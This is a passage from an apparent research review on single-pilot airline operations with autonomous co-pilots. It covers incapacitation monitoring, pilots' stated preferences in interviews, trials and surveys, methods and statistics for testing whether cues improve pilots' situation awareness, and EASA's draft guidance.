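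A better first response is to show the pilot what the system has inferred and ask for a response. The display could report "no activity for 12 minutes" and give the pilot 15 seconds to touch a button before the alarm sounds. That is a small part of the 90 seconds that human colleagues took on average to notice subtle incapacitation. A pilot who has collapsed won't respond, but one who is confused may press the button out of habit. Similarly, if the system lets pilots cancel a takeover, a disoriented pilot could cancel it. The software could instead ask a question that requires understanding, such as what altitude the controller last assigned, but frequent questions would be irritating.

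Researchers have proposed monitoring blood oxygen in the brain, heart-rate variability, blinking and pupil size. *Human factors engineering research on single pilot operations for large commercial aircraft* concludes that researchers still need to establish which measures work best and when each should trigger an alarm. It also notes that conversations with ground staff could help reveal a pilot's condition. Speech could help when the tracker has lost the pilot's eyes, but not when a confused pilot still gives the expected replies.

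### Objections to being watched

The pilots' union ALPA (2025) objects that current technology cannot reliably detect incapacitation. The false-alarm calculation suggests that reliable detection is hard to achieve. The two-pilot trials that EASA wants would be a good way to measure false alarms, since the second pilot could say immediately whether the first was ill or just reading.

Privacy is a separate objection, and more accurate sensing could strengthen it. Pilots must pass regular medical examinations to keep their licences, so a record of drowsiness or an irregular heartbeat could threaten a career. Dormoy and colleagues propose that the infrared cameras used to track gestures also be used to recognise emotions from pilots' faces, because emotions affect attention and motivation. A pilot who accepted a camera in order to acknowledge radio messages by gesture might reasonably object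 to having their emotions monitored.

Pilots already work under a colleague's constant observation, but that only partly answers the privacy concern, because a colleague doesn't keep a searchable recording of every blink. A more convincing answer is to limit what the system keeps and how the airline can use it, for example by processing video on board, deleting it immediately and barring the airline from using the results for discipline. PEGGASUS obtained ethics approval and followed European data-protection law, but volunteers can withdraw from a study more easily than employees can refuse a camera at work.

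Comfort seems to be less of an obstacle. The airline pilots in the PEGGASUS trial rated its dashboard cameras more comfortable and less distracting than head-mounted eye trackers. The Chinese review also recommends sensors that pilots don't have to wear or operate.

Monitoring could also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Pilots who know that stillness triggers an alarm may touch a knob every few minutes to prevent it. The software would then record activity from a pilot who was barely awake, and a human colleague could mistake the movement for work.

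## Asking pilots what they prefer

Pilots found PEGGASUS's cameras comfortable, complained about NASA's constant announcements and liked the idea of FOCUS's boxes but objected when there were too many. Researchers collect opinions like these in nearly every cockpit trial, partly because a questionnaire is much easier to run than a test of what the pilot knew. These opinions matter because pilots who dislike a system may switch it off or refuse to fly with it. But very few pilots have flown with anything like an autonomous crew member, so many of their answers are guesses. The evidence comes from interviews, small simulator trials and online surveys.

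### Four interviews and 33 requirements

Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa (2021) began their case study of single-pilot flying, *Toward Human–Autonomy Teaming in Single-Pilot Operations*, by reviewing the published plans and interviewing four licensed pilots about how airline crews make decisions today and what might go wrong if software replaced the second pilot.

They then built two models of the work, one of its goals, functions and limits, and the other of the crew's step-by-step decisions. When they redrew both models for one pilot and a machine, they found jobs that nobody would be doing. For example, two pilots can each see whether the other needs medical attention. A lone pilot would need software to check on them and reassess how tasks are divided if their performance drops.

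The result was 33 requirements covering coordination, the division of tasks and authority, what the interface shows, training and regulation. They came from documents and models as well as interviews, so not all of them were requests from pilots.

The pilots talked a lot about judgement. A captain can assume that a new first officer has a certain level of judgement, because airlines train and test for it, but can't assume the same of software. The pilots wanted to know how much experience and knowledge the software had so they could tell what to expect of it.

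### Twenty pilots and a set of named plays

Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa next had 20 pilots fly a simulator with a prototype autonomous co-pilot. The pilots delegated work to it through an interface called Playbook, which borrows an idea from team sports. A play is a plan with a name that everyone on the team knows, so calling the name is enough to start it. A diversion might go like this:

1. The pilot calls the "divert" play.
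2. The software proposes an airport and a route, and shows which steps it will do and which it is leaving to the pilot.
3. The pilot changes the airport, or takes back one of the steps.
4. Both carry out their parts, and the pilot follows the software's progress on the screen.

A play is also a good source of cues. A pilot who knows the play can predict the software's next step and needs a prominent cue mainly when the software departs from it.

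The pilots relied on the interface to see what the co-pilot was doing and why. They felt they had become supervisors, and they were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible. Because they could delegate so much, they did not expect their workload to be much higher than in a two-pilot crew. They also wanted the final say and the power to step in whenever safety required it.

A pilot can delegate a lot and still keep the final say only if they can see enough to know when to step in. The Delft students felt less aware of their software partner's work as they gave it more of the decisions. Pilots who want to hand over nearly everything therefore need good cues, even if they don't realise it.

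The pilots were less satisfied with the autonomous co-pilot as a colleague. They wanted it to take a fuller part in decisions and to communicate more like a person. Tokadlı and Dorneich's later synthesis adds that participants wanted non-verbal information as well as speech. Some pilots thought differently about working with software after the trial, but they still preferred a human co-pilot. Tokadlı and colleagues also report that pilots preferred Playbook as a way of collaborating with the machine, though liking the interface does not mean they wanted an autonomous co-pilot.

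The pilots also had trouble telling "automation" from "autonomy", which Tokadlı and Dorneich attributed to the co-pilot's lack of human-like characteristics. They may be right, but researchers also disagree about the distinction, so the pilots' confusion is weak evidence that the co-pilot needed to be more like a person.

### Did anyone ask for a robot?

In their synthesis, Tokadlı and Dorneich write that both case studies, the Playbook trial and the simulated Mars station, showed that people prefer a physically present teammate to one built into the aircraft or station. They therefore recommend that designers give autonomous crew members a body.

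The two trials, as the synthesis describes them, could not have tested this. The pilots used a screen interface attached to a flight simulator, and the participants on the Mars station compared two kinds of on-screen feedback. Neither description includes a robot or even an animated figure, so neither trial seems to have compared machines with and without bodies.

The synthesis reports that pilots in the Playbook trial "stated the need of human-like appearance", so at least some of them mentioned it. It doesn't report how many did, or what the researchers had asked. Two out of 20 pilots volunteering the idea would mean something very different from 18 out of 20 agreeing when an interviewer suggested it. The Playbook paper's abstract stresses human-like communication but doesn't mention a body or appearance.

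Part of the problem may be that Tokadlı and Dorneich use the word "embodied" loosely. In another passage, they write that people saw the machine as more of a teammate when it was embodied and gave cues to its actions, citing the Mars station experiment. But that experiment varied the graphics. If "embodied" here means only that people could see the machine's actions, the finding supports marking a valve on a screen at least as much as it supports using a robot. The synthesis leaves physical embodiment to future work.

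The preference is still worth following up, because a designer needs to know what pilots miss before paying for a robot. Pilots who have just flown with software on a screen may notice that something is missing and say they want a body because that is an obvious way to describe it. They could be missing early warning of an action, which a moving lever might provide, or a sense of company, which a lever would not provide.

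*Characteristics of Human-Autonomy Teaming for Future Aerospace Operations* (Tokadlı and Dorneich, 2022), a conference paper, also reports the same two case studies. It derives 39 requirements from them, while the later synthesis has 36. No new pilots took part, so a preference that appears in several of these papers should count only once.

### Pilots who worried about clumsy software

The synthesis also relies on *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, for which Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four men with an average of 9,230 flying hours. Three were test pilots who had flown fighters, and the fourth was a former airline pilot. Each interview took place by phone or video call and lasted about an hour and a half.

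All four pilots talked about AI as a single being, rather like a co-pilot, and judged it by that standard. They complained that existing systems could not communicate as people do. One gave the example of a colleague asking, "Did you also hear something?" The colleague is warning that something may be wrong and checking whether the other pilot noticed it too.

Their greatest worry was what Wiener called clumsy automation, which reduces workload when it is already low and adds to it when it is too high. One pilot said that "if everything goes as planned, flight automation is a dream", but that the trouble starts when plans change. He said that if a research prototype he had tried were a co-pilot, he would throw it off his flight deck because it failed to plan ahead.

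Zhang and colleagues conclude that an artificial co-pilot would have to master the full complexity of flying before it was much help, and that for the foreseeable future designers should look for other ways to use AI. Tokadlı and Dorneich cite the study among those recommending human-like behaviour and features, though its conclusion is closer to the opposite. The pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed described confirming checklist items by checking how the aircraft's systems responded to each step. Tokadlı and Dorneich's synthesis cites the interviews as showing that pilots do this by watching a colleague's body, but the published paper contains no such finding.

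The two groups of pilots agreed on who should have the final say, but perhaps not on how often the machine should ask permission. According to the synthesis, people expected an autonomous crew member to learn their preferences and stop asking about similar tasks. One of Zhang's pilots wanted to be involved "before my aircraft does anything automatically". Another scorned an assistant that questions everything the pilot does. A machine that announces an action and leaves time for a veto might satisfy all of them, but not if it did so for every small correction.

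Zhang and colleagues are confident that a larger sample would have given similar results. Whether that is reasonable depends on the result. If 30 per cent of all pilots share a concern and would mention it when asked, the chance that at least one of four randomly chosen pilots raises it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. For a concern that 10 per cent share, the chance is 34 per cent with four pilots and 88 per cent with 20. Four interviews are therefore likely to reveal common concerns, but they can easily miss rarer ones and are too few to estimate reliably how common any concern is.

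### What pilots chose and what they used

The trial of NASA's diversion tool, published in 2018, measured preference more carefully. Each of the 12 airline pilots flew three emergencies with the teaming features and three without, and half started with each version. Afterwards they marked their preference on a scale with "no preference" in the middle. They strongly favoured the version with the features on four of the five questions. On the other question, about situation awareness, the difference was not significant.

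The pilots were less enthusiastic in practice than in their preference scores. Five of the 12 never moved the sliders that set the software's priorities, and two more moved them in only one of their three flights. The pilots had little training with the sliders, and may still have found them useful to look at. But a designer who read only the preference scores would probably have concluded that pilots wanted to negotiate with the machine.

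Pilots flying with the features also had an electronic checklist, while those flying without them had to find the right page in a paper manual. Pilots may have preferred flying with the features partly because they didn't have to look things up.

### Surveys of pilots who have not tried it

Surveys reach many more people, but respondents usually have to imagine the system. For *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026) surveyed 125 active, former and trainee pilots online. About 81 per cent rejected reduced crews. On a scale from 1 to 5, acceptance averaged 2.12 for having one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests, and 1.59 for having a single pilot throughout the flight. In their written answers, many pilots described automation as valuable support but not as a replacement for a colleague.

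Pilots who trusted automation more were more accepting (r = 0.32), and older pilots were less accepting (r = −0.21). Both correlations are modest, with trust accounting for about 10 per cent of the variation in acceptance. The survey can't show whether trust leads to acceptance or the reverse, since pilots who already oppose single-pilot flying may be inclined to rate automation poorly.

Kranich and colleagues found no significant link between pilots' attitudes and job insecurity, and infer that these attitudes depend on safety and not on careers. The survey is too small to establish this. The correlation was −0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.10, so the true link could be as strong as the one with age. Pilots who fear for their jobs may also prefer to talk about safety instead.

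Pilots who answer such surveys have already heard the arguments. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, the international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) told the United Nations' aviation agency that both concepts "raise great concern". The pilots may well be right, but because the 125 answers were given during a campaign, they are not independent assessments of the risk.

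In *Enhancing Safety and Workload Management in eVTOL Cockpits*, Alomar and Shafqat (2026) asked about small electric aircraft that take off vertically, which many manufacturers intend for a single pilot. Their 50 respondents, recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts, saw maintaining situation awareness without a co-pilot as the main challenge. For busy moments they preferred physical controls and head-up displays, which let the pilot keep looking outside. The paper presents the answers as pilots' perceptions, but engineers and human-factors specialists also took part, and trust in an AI co-pilot varied with professional expertise. Alomar and Shafqat sensibly treat their statistics as indicating trends.

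The table sets out how little most of these people had been able to try.

| People asked | What the study let them try | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 4 licensed pilots, interviewed | Nothing | Judgement and teamwork matter most |
| 20 pilots in the Playbook trial | A simulated autonomous co-pilot with a screen interface | Delegate a lot, keep the final say, communicate like a person, but still prefer a human |
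| 4 experienced pilots, mostly test pilots | Nothing, though one described a prototype he had used | AI could help if it doesn't become a burden |
| 12 airline pilots in the diversion trial | The same tool with and without teaming features | Strong preference for the features |
| 125 active, former and trainee pilots, online | Nothing | Reject reduced crews, especially a single pilot throughout |
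| 50 aviation professionals, online | Nothing | Prefer controls and displays that let the pilot look outside |

In every group that discussed the question, people wanted a human to stay in charge or a second human to stay aboard. It is much less clear whether people want the machine to resemble a person.

### What an opinion is good for

Pilots are the best authority on whether they would accept a system and on what annoys them. If four out of five say they would not fly under some arrangement, an airline has a problem even if the pilots are wrong about the risk. NASA's separated pilots could tell without a performance test that there were too many announcements.

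Pilots can often identify missing information, too. In the diversion trial, the traffic display did not show storms, so the software sometimes seemed to avoid clear air for no reason. Pilots asked for the weather to be added, which led the designers to the fix more directly than any awareness score would have.

Pilots' opinions are much less reliable when the question is what they failed to notice. The pilots in Zhang's study said they had no difficulty monitoring the automation, and some were irritated by the question. Yet most of the pilots Sarter and Woods tested did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines. A pilot who has lost track of the automation can't report it until something reveals the mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against taking their pilots' confidence at face value.

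Pilots may also find a cue useful without acting on it sooner. In the German sidestick experiment, pilots valued the moving stick but did not take over any earlier with it. The same could be true of a robot, a moving lever or a set of graphics that pilots say they prefer.

### Asking a better question

Most people will say yes to a question such as "Would you like the machine to be physically present?", because they give up nothing by agreeing. To find out whether pilots want an autonomous crew member to have a body, a researcher could let each pilot fly with three versions of it. In the first, a robot arm lowers the landing gear. In the second, the landing gear lever moves by itself, and in the third, a graphic marks the lever's position on a display. The speech and the software's decisions should be identical, so that pilots don't choose a version for its better explanations. The order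 should vary between pilots, because people tend to compare later versions with the first one they tried.

The pilots should then have to choose. "Which of these would you take on tomorrow's flight?" is harder to answer politely than a rating out of five, and "Which would you give up to save a display?" is harder still. With 20 pilots and two options, at least 15 would have to choose the same one to make chance an unlikely explanation (p = 0.04), since 14 would give a p-value of 0.12. Four pilots choosing at random between the two options would all agree one time in eight.

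Asking pilots after something has gone wrong is just as important. If software fails on one flight in 100 and 20 pilots each fly once, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them will see a failure before rating it. The researcher therefore has to stage a failure, for example by having the software set the wrong altitude, and ask the same questions before and after. A robot that pilots liked on a normal flight may get in the way when they need to reach a lever. Pilots might also like the robot more after a failure, if seeing its arm move towards the wrong control let them stop it.

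Conversation is harder to offer in a trial because the prototype may not be able to hold one. Minaskan and colleagues had a hidden person speak for their assistant, so pilots could react to a conversation they had actually had. But the pilots were reacting to a human's timing and good sense, so even if they loved the conversation, they might not tolerate the software.

A researcher can also compare pilots' answers with what they did in flight. According to CORDIS, researchers in the JARVIS trials recorded the pilots' strategic decisions during the flight, and afterwards asked them for feedback and how much they trusted the assistant. If a pilot reports high trust but rejected most of the assistant's advice, the researcher can ask why while the pilot still remembers the flight clearly.

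## Testing whether the cues improve awareness

Pilots can say whether they like a cue, but not how many of the machine's actions they missed while using it, so researchers have to compare what the pilot knows with what the machine was doing. Most methods for this come from simulator studies of pilots and air traffic controllers using conventional automation. Researchers have only begun to apply them to autonomous crew members, and the most complete example tested people who were not pilots.

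### Planning the test

Suppose a designer makes the landing-gear lever move by itself whenever the software lowers the gear, and wants to know whether this helps. The evaluation could go like this:

1. List what the pilot needs to know about the machine in each phase of flight.
2. Build two versions of the system that differ only in the moving lever, with the same speech, decisions and mistakes.
3. Write the questions and the scoring rules before anyone flies.
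4. Train the pilots on both versions until their results stop improving.
5. Have every pilot fly both versions, half of them starting with each. Include quiet and busy flights, and a few machine errors at unpredictable moments.
6. Stop some of the flights to ask questions, but don't interrupt the flights with errors, because a question about the gear would prompt the pilot to check it.
7. Collect ratings of awareness, workload and preference at the end, and report them separately from the test results.

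The list in the first step keeps the test fair. Without it, the researcher might ask about every small fuel transfer, and pilots would lose marks for ignoring them, even though they are usually right to do so.

### What each measure captures

The most direct method is to freeze the simulator, blank the displays and ask the pilot questions, as Sampaio did with helicopter instructors. This is the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT). With an autonomous crew member, the questions should cover all three levels of awareness:

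- **Perceiving:** which system did the machine operate last?
- **Understanding:** why is it slowing the aircraft?
- **Projecting:** what will it do next if you do nothing?

SAGAT doesn't rely on pilots' judgements of their own awareness. But Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, point out that it may test memory instead of awareness. A pilot who knows where to find the fuel quantities has little reason to memorise them, so SAGAT can underrate a display that makes them quick to look up. The freezes also interrupt the pilot's work and can't be done in a real aircraft. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) combined 14 reviews covering more than 477 studies and found 38 measurement tools, most with little evidence that they work. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, though it also had usability problems.

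In the situation present assessment method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the displays stay on. The pilot accepts a question when ready and answers it while flying, and the researcher records both the answer and the time it took. If asked for the altitude, a pilot who answers in one second either knew it or knew where to look, while one who takes eight seconds probably had to search. The method suits cues on displays, which are largely meant to make information easy to find. However, the question can direct the pilot to the information. A pilot asked about the fuel may open the fuel page and discover a leak that the cue had failed to reveal.

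Self-ratings are much easier to collect, but the situation awareness rating technique (SART), which the Co2Team researchers used, partly measures workload because its score subtracts the demand on the pilot's attention. Suppose a pilot rates understanding and available attention at 5 out of 7 on two flights, but demand at 2 on the first and 6 on the second. The score falls from 8 to 4, although the pilot reports understanding both flights equally well. Nguyen and colleagues add that people who performed well tend to rate their awareness as good, and that people easily forget the periods when it was poor. A cue that exposed the machine's mistakes could lower pilots' ratings by showing them how much they had been missing.

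Eye tracking can show whether the pilot looked at the altitude after the machine changed it, and how soon. It doesn't interrupt the flight, but people can look at a value without taking it in, and they can notice a linked stick moving without looking at it. Comparing a moving control with a graphic by eye tracking alone would therefore unfairly favor the graphic.

The researcher can also plant an error, for instance by having the machine select 6,000 feet after a clearance to 8,000, and see whether the pilot catches it. This test comes closest to what the cues are for. But the pilot also has to remember the clearance, so a miss doesn't always mean the cue failed. Some pilots may notice the error but wait before acting, as the pilots in the German sidestick experiment may have done, so they should have an easy way to report a doubt without taking control, such as a button or an agreed word.

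How well the flight goes is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. Nguyen and colleagues note that an expert can do well with poor awareness and a novice can do badly even with good awareness.

### Scoring the answers against the machine's log

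To score the answers, the researcher needs a timed log of what the machine was doing and a separate record of what it should have been doing. Suppose the log shows the machine descending to 6,000 feet, but air traffic control cleared the aircraft to 8,000. The simulator freezes, and the pilot answers two questions.

| "What altitude is the machine descending to?" | "What altitude are we cleared to?" | What the answers show |
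|---|---|---|
| 6,000 feet | 8,000 feet | The pilot knows that the machine is making a mistake |
| 8,000 feet | 8,000 feet | The pilot knows the clearance but not what the machine is doing |
| 6,000 feet | 6,000 feet | The pilot and the machine agree, and both are wrong |
| 8,000 feet | 6,000 feet | The pilot is wrong about both |

A score based only on agreement with the machine would give full marks to the pilot in the third row, who has no reason to stop the descent, and penalise the pilot in the first row, who has a reason to stop it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model of team awareness, by Shu and Furuta, that also includes what each member believes about the other. The researcher could apply this model by asking a third question, such as whether the machine has registered that the pilot has chosen a different runway, and checking the answer against the log.

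Some agreement happens by chance. Suppose the question is who is handling the radio, and at 32 of 40 freezes it is the machine. A pilot who always answers "the machine" is right 80 per cent of the time without paying any attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For that pilot, the chance agreement is also 80 per cent, so kappa is 0. Another pilot answers correctly at 30 of those 32 freezes and at 6 of the other 8, so the agreement is 90 per cent. This pilot also answers "the machine" 32 times, so the chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, and kappa is 0.69.

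The scoring rules must also account for timing. No cue could inform a pilot about a change the machine made a tenth of a second before the freeze, so the researcher might exclude changes made in the last two seconds. For questions about the future, the right answer is what the machine planned at the moment of the freeze, even if it would have changed its plan later.

Manufacturers may have to build much of this log anyway. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA wants recordings that let accident investigators reconstruct a system's inputs and outputs in sequence and identify when its cooperation with the user broke down. These recordings may have to include images of what the user was doing.

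### Telling awareness from suspicion

Suppose a pilot sees 60 machine actions with a cue and 60 without, and in each set 20 of the actions are wrong. The pilot catches 18 of the 20 errors with the cue and 12 without it. In each set, the pilot also objects to 4 of the 40 correct actions (false alarms).

The false alarms matter because a pilot who objected to everything would catch every error. A measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime") takes both into account:

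d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. A d′ of 0 means the pilot can't tell right actions from wrong ones.

| Invented result | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 12 of 20 | 4 of 40 | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.5 |
| With the cue | 18 of 20 | 4 of 40 | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.6 |
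| With a cue that only makes the pilot suspicious | 18 of 20 | 16 of 40 | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.5 |

The pilot catches as many errors with the cue in the last row as with the good cue, but d′ is no higher than with no cue, because the pilot is just objecting more often. A researcher who reported only the errors caught would consider the two cues equally good.

These results come from one pilot and are less certain than they look. If each action is treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement in d′ runs from about −0.2 to 2.2, so the cue might have had no effect. The researcher should calculate d′ for each of many pilots and then compare each pilot's two scores. If a pilot catches all 20 errors, the z-score for their hit rate is infinite. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, and to adjust every pilot's hits and false alarms the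 same way.

The example also contains far more errors than any acceptable machine would make. If only one action in 1,000 were wrong and the pilot kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, the pilot would object needlessly about 111 times for every error caught. Pilots would soon object less often and so miss more errors. The experiment can show which version makes errors easier to recognise, but not how many errors pilots would catch in service.

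### How many pilots the test needs

The number of pilots depends on how large the improvement is compared with how much it varies between pilots. If d′ improves by 0.4 on average and the standard deviation of the pilots' improvements is 0.8, the effect size is 0.5, which researchers usually call medium. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a comparison in which every pilot flies both versions needs roughly this many pilots:

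n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² = 31

The exact calculation gives 34 pilots, because the researcher must also estimate the standard deviation from the data. With 20 pilots, the chance of detecting the effect is only about 56 per cent, and a trial of that size reliably detects only effects of about 0.66 or more. Wolfert's 20 pilots were enough to show the effects of linked sticks because those effects were so large, but an icon on a display may well help much less.

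Using a separate group for each version requires more pilots. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups' scores takes about 64 pilots per group, far more than took part in the Co2Team trials. If a small trial finds no significant difference, the researcher should report the confidence interval, which shows how large a benefit the trial could have missed.

### An automated pilot and a crew member who cannot fly

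*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes a 2024 study at the Georgia Institute of Technology that used several of these measures. Twenty-eight people aged 19 to 35 each played an intelligence analyst in a simulated aircraft cabin. They had to find armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. A ring on the map showed the range of each enemy ship's weapons, and the aircraft took damage if it entered a ring.

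The automated pilot had two behaviours. In the simpler one, Waypoint, it followed a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to redirect it around the rings. In the more complex one, Collision Avoidance, it steered around the rings by itself. The researchers tested both behaviours with few ships and with many.

With many ships, Collision Avoidance reduced the damage. It also made the teams' results more consistent. On a 0-to-1 score combining damage and time, the middle half of the results spanned 0.057, compared with 0.163 for Waypoint. But the missions took longer, and the analysts seemed to know less about the situation. After the busy Waypoint scenario, 70.3 per cent correctly answered a question about it, compared with 44.4 per cent after the busy Collision Avoidance scenario. With few ships, awareness did not differ between the two behaviours.

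The drop is weaker evidence than it appears, because participants answered only one question per scenario and the question differed each time. After the busy Waypoint scenario, they estimated how many red targets had appeared. After the busy Collision Avoidance scenario, they identified which quadrant of the search area had the fewest ships. The second question may have been harder. Neither question was about what the automated pilot was doing, so the study measured awareness of the ships, not shared awareness between the crew members.

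Eye trackers showed that the participants looked at their workstation more when there were more ships (p = 0.023), but about equally with both behaviours. If they really were less aware with Collision Avoidance, it was not because they looked at the workstation less.

When there were many ships, the collision-avoidance software sometimes failed to find a safe path. It then kept flying the aircraft into the ring without warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the analyst redirected it. These failures were an accidental version of the planted-error test, but the paper doesn't report how many of the failures participants caught. A message that the software had found no safe path would have been an obvious cue to add.

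Participants who had experienced a failure said in interviews that they trusted the automated pilot less afterwards. Most participants said that in real life they would trust it with general navigation but would be reluctant to trust it close to enemy ships. Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that people adjusted their trust appropriately, which is plausible because the failures happened close to enemy ships. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire only once, after the last scenario, so there was no earlier score for comparison.

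The main complaint was that the system was not transparent. Several participants said it didn't turn immediately when they chose a new point. The map showed a straight line to that point, but the aircraft had to fly a curve, so Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest drawing the curve instead. A couple of participants thought the automated pilot was deliberately moving the aircraft to suggest something to them, although nobody had designed it to do that. People can evidently read intentions into a machine's ordinary movements, as pilots do with each other's, but they may misinterpret the machine's.

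### How a test can mislead

A new cue attracts attention partly because it is new. If pilots catch 90 per cent of errors on their first flight with it and 70 per cent on their sixth, an average of 80 per cent doesn't show the decline. A good cue can also look useless at first if pilots haven't yet learned to rely on it. The researcher should report the results flight by flight and, if possible, test the pilots again a few weeks later.

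A cue for emergencies needs to be tested in conditions close to an emergency. In an easy scenario, a pilot has time to check everything and may do equally well with or without the cue. In the Georgia Tech study, awareness differed only when there were many ships, and on the simulated Mars station, which display was faster depended on the task load.

If the machine never fails during a test, a pilot can score well without watching it. For example, if it always descends to the cleared altitude, a pilot who just assumes so will answer every question about its target correctly, even on SAGAT. Planted errors separate this pilot from one who is paying attention, which is a good reason to include a few even when the researcher is mainly measuring awareness through questions.

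Liking a machine is also easy to mistake for being aware of what it is doing. The Georgia Tech participants appreciated the Collision Avoidance behaviour, even though they scored worse on awareness with it in the busy scenario. They were satisfied with what the automated pilot contributed, but most did not find it cooperative or easy to interact with. A single rating of the machine as a teammate would have hidden the differences between these answers, and none of the answers shows whether a person knew where the aircraft was about to turn.

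### What EASA's guidance covers

A regulator would want to know whether the cues work for the whole job the manufacturer proposes. EASA's most detailed guidance on this, which is not yet law, is the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024. It sets objectives for systems that assist people or work with them.

One objective is for the system to support shared awareness. EASA says this should reflect the user's own awareness, and that the system should be able to update its picture of the situation at the user's request. This ability helps when the machine has missed something, but if the pilot has misheard the clearance and the machine adopts the pilot's version, both will be wrong. Evaluators should therefore introduce some pilot errors too, for example by making a radio message hard to hear, and test whether the machine's cues help the pilot discover the mistake.

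EASA treats gestures as communication from the user to the machine, so its guidance on gestures covers a pilot who points at a map, but not a robot arm that reaches for a lever. Gestures should suggest their meaning, so that if a finger pointing up means climb, a finger pointing down means descend. The system should not require a gesture when the pilot's hands are busy, and it should acknowledge each gesture and let the pilot cancel it. It should also ignore unintentional gestures. A researcher could test this with d′, by counting how often the system responds to deliberate gestures and how often it responds to unintentional ones.

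For speech, EASA wants the system to detect when the pilot has misunderstood it by checking the pilot's reply and control inputs. It should then repeat or explain the message, or add a visual or tactile cue. It should also take turns in conversation and stay quiet when the pilot is busy, unless the message is urgent. EASA acknowledges that a machine may lack the non-verbal cues people use to judge when to speak. Human-like speech can also lead users to overestimate what a system can do, so the system should inform them of its limits.

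EASA expects systems to combine these channels and switch between them. A machine might speak when the pilot's hands are occupied, and use a display or vibration when the pilot is listening to the radio. If speech recognition starts to fail, the system must offer another channel and confirm that it is working, because muting alone isn't enough. The switch itself needs testing, since a pilot who has heard every altitude change announced for an hour may take silence to mean that nothing has changed, and miss a change shown only on a display.

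EASA also considers when a cue should appear. If a system can lower the landing gear, it should inform the crew beforehand, because the gear affects how the aircraft flies. An evaluation should therefore measure whether pilots knew about an action in time to object.

### The rules and the missing test method

Binding requirements are still some way off. EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but according to AVweb it closed in March 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had not published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

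EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The new issue adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is aboard the aircraft to see a lever move, the awareness of a person on the ground is what matters.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions as well as normal ones, and whether the role expected of the human is realistic in all of them. EASA added that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A manufacturer that relies on the pilot to catch the software's errors would need results from busy flights in which the software makes errors, and a high satisfaction rating would not answer either question.

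There is no agreed way to produce that evidence. A manufacturer's safety assessment has to include assumptions about how the crew will respond to each failure. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper on electric air taxis by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, reports that the industry has no well-established document on how to validate those assumptions. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two standards committees to address the problem, and a subcommittee has begun drafting reports. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Proposed Standard Human AI Systems Test Evaluation HAISTE* would cover both how AI affects people's thinking and how well people and AI perform together.

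The NASA paper also gives reasons not to assume that the human will catch everything. In one project, Penn State researchers modelled a day of 60 delivery flights in which one vehicle had a degraded battery. They tried several ways for the simulated crew members to monitor each other, and none detected the problem perfectly. The results depended on who had which information and when they checked it. Because the crew members were simulated, these limits came from how the work was organised, not from boredom or distraction. The researchers also found that agents tend to delay or skip checks when they have more to do, and that a missed check usually goes unnoticed if nothing is wrong. An evaluator should therefore count pilots' missed checks as well as their errors.

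Some of the planted errors should be ones that no checklist covers. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctioned in 55 per cent of these incidents, and in more than 45 per cent of the incidents with malfunctions, the crew had no procedure to follow.

Neogi and colleagues warn that early enthusiasm for a new technology can lead people to overestimate its benefits, and they expect even careful researchers to miss some of the right questions. They recommend introducing new human-machine teams in stages, starting with work such as fighting wildfires and hurricane relief, where the public benefit may justify more risk. Operators would collect data throughout to find problems before they cause an accident.
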